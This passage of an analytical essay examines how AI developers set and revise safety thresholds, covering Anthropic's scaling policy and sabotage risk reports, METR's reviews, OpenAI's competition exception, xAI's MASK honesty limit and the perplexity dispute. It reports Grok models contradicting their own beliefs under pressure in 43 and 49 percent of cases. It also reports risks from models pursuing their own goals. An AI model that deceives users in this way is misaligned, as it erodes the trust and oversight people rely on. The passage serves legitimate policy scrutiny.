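Anthropic must still publicly defend a decision to go ahead, which was a useful feature of the old exception. If it concludes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to say so in a published risk report and compare its safeguards with its rivals'. If that argument plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company could still release the model after meeting these requirements.

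### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will openly grade its progress. It hopes the prospect of embarrassment will motivate its staff.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives a goal the company set in February 2026, which was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or exceed everything found by participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

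This goal has most of the parts of a good criterion: a claim, an observation, a date, a demanding comparison and original wording that anyone can still read. But Anthropic itself was to judge whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and that test leaves plenty of room for judgment. Missing the date would have had no consequence beyond embarrassment.

Another goal only required Anthropic to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic met it by April and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. A company that grades its own progress has an incentive to include some such goals, since starting a project is much easier than making it succeed.

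### The moving threshold for AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. From March 2025 it had two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models that pursue goals of their own and explaining how it had reduced them.

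On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. But it said that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, the company removed the lower level and the requirement to write an affirmative case.

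Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic abolished the level to avoid crossing it. But the rewrite meant that the company never had to judge its next models against the level they were closest to.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects every leading developer to change a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would still like them to honour thresholds when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

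The remaining level requires the pace of progress to double, which under version 3.4 means that one year brings the progress that would normally take two. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so the pace has doubled if developers achieve that in one year.

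It must also be plausible that AI, and not just extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold as well.

Version 3.1 had clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But some readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean productivity. Productivity would probably double before progress does, since faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

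### How far below two

Outsiders have been able to check part of Anthropic's judgment on this threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 argument that the risk was very low and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

The next review concerned the August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but it would also accurately describe 1.1, from which a reader would draw a very different conclusion.

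METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the speedup in 2025.

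On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had said in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

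The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This is a sensible precaution, since benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them and a company that waited for proof would act too late. Anthropic had also admitted in an earlier amendment that it had recognized a significant past acceleration only afterwards.

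But a threshold that depends on a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it saw.

The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will assess its models more honestly when crossing a threshold doesn't force it to pause. It fits equally well with a less flattering explanation: Anthropic could declare the threshold crossed because doing so now required little of it. Its plan for this threshold consists of security research, detailed records of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards, and externally reviewed reports, and doesn't include a pause.

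### A delay without a criterion

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

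In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry has to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei described the release delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. Amodei wants everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter.

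A six-week delay hurts a company whose main rivals are within a few months of it, so this is some evidence that a developer can restrain itself without a binding promise. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 7 percent. But the delay doesn't test the threshold, because Anthropic hadn't committed to any delay beforehand.

The condition for ending the delay is also vague. Anthropic will extend the delay if, in January, it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Nobody outside the company can tell what would satisfy it. It could have promised, for instance, to start training only after an outside firm had tried for two weeks to steal a set of dummy weights and failed.

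### OpenAI's exception and xAI's number

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI wrote an exception for competition into its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

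This resembles the decision trees that Nosek and colleagues recommend to researchers. A company that announces its exceptions early has less need to invent them later, and the duty to acknowledge an adjustment prevents a silent deviation. But OpenAI judges every condition itself, and "comparable safeguards" is a loose standard because a company can usually find some respect in which a rival's safeguards are worse.

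The AI company xAI instead set a numerical threshold. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK before it can be deployed. MASK treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, then pressures it to say something else, for example by having it play a spokesperson with something to hide. The score is the share of cases in which the model contradicts its own belief.

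Grok 4 and its successor, Grok 4.1, both met xAI's published threshold for dishonesty. According to xAI's model cards, Grok 4 was dishonest in 43 percent of cases, and Grok 4.1 was dishonest in 49 percent when it used its reasoning mode.

Anyone can apply this criterion, unlike most of Anthropic's thresholds. But it is extremely lenient, and a model can get worse and still pass, as Grok 4.1 did. Its score of 49 percent was also too close to the limit to mean much, because on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily shift the score by three points in either direction. xAI would therefore have needed a rule for repeating the test after a narrow pass.

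xAI's framework appeared in the same month as Grok 4's model card and after the model's release. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company chose its limit before it knew the score. If it already knew that its model was dishonest 43 percent of the time, a limit of 50 percent was not a risky prediction.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two largest American developers began to argue about a numerical limit that might apply to the whole industry. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that any developer that wants to pass a limit first show that its safeguards are adequate. This is another if-then commitment, but developers would share it, which would answer Anthropic's complaint that it can't slow down alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can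 get*, an article in The Next Web, reports that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because a computer can calculate this single number from any text, and interpreting it doesn't require a panel of experts.

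Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

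Kaplan's objection about gaming seems right. Developers normally want low perplexity, but under a perplexity limit they would want their most capable models to score badly. They could train a model to predict certain kinds of text less well, or give a modest model better tools. An auditor could make gaming harder by choosing the test text in secret, but the test would still miss abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

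The dispute shows a trade-off that also appears in the companies' own policies. Anthropic's definition of a doubling is closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but two groups of experts with access to private data couldn't agree with confidence on whether the company had reached it. Perplexity would be much easier to agree on. A combined rule might work better than either. Developers could examine a model more closely when its perplexity is low and use other tests to decide whether it is safe. They would not treat high perplexity as proof of safety.

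### What outside auditors could enforce

In September 2026 leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's parent company SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

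They could begin with the companies' own policies, but some promises are much easier to audit than others. The examples in the table come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| What Anthropic says it will do | Whether an auditor could find a breach |
|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the dates |
| Share the full report with at least 200 employees | Yes, from internal records |
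| Analyse a much riskier internal model within 30 days | Partly, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that the model is much riskier |
| Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Partly, because the auditor would have to test their strength |
| Delay development if it has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained | Hardly, because Anthropic judges both its lead and the argument |
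| Meet the goals in its roadmap | No, because they are not binding |

Promises about procedure are the easiest to enforce. Anthropic already plans to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. Under its policy, the review will not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and went to the right people even if its conclusion was wrong. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser.

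Auditors could also settle what the policy requires when its wording is unclear. Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. In November the company declared that it had met this threshold based on its overall progress and future models, although its newest model had not. Whether the next report needs a review under this rule is debatable, and the company has an interest in the answer.

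Readers may also lack access to the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe many of them in general terms. Readers still have to trust METR for much of its reasoning, although this is better than having to trust the company.

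An auditor could hold each company to the version of its policy in force before it began testing a model, which is simpler and requires no secrets. Goldacre and colleagues did this for medical trials by searching the registry for the last entry made before each trial started. In May 2025, such an auditor would have assessed Anthropic's security against the original standard for insiders and published the result, and the company could have explained why it thought the standard was unreasonable.

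Publishing a breach may be the only penalty under a voluntary accord. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily break the law. Amodei has asked Congress for a federal law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access. Such an evaluator could see a test result the day it came in, before anyone had time to revise the threshold.
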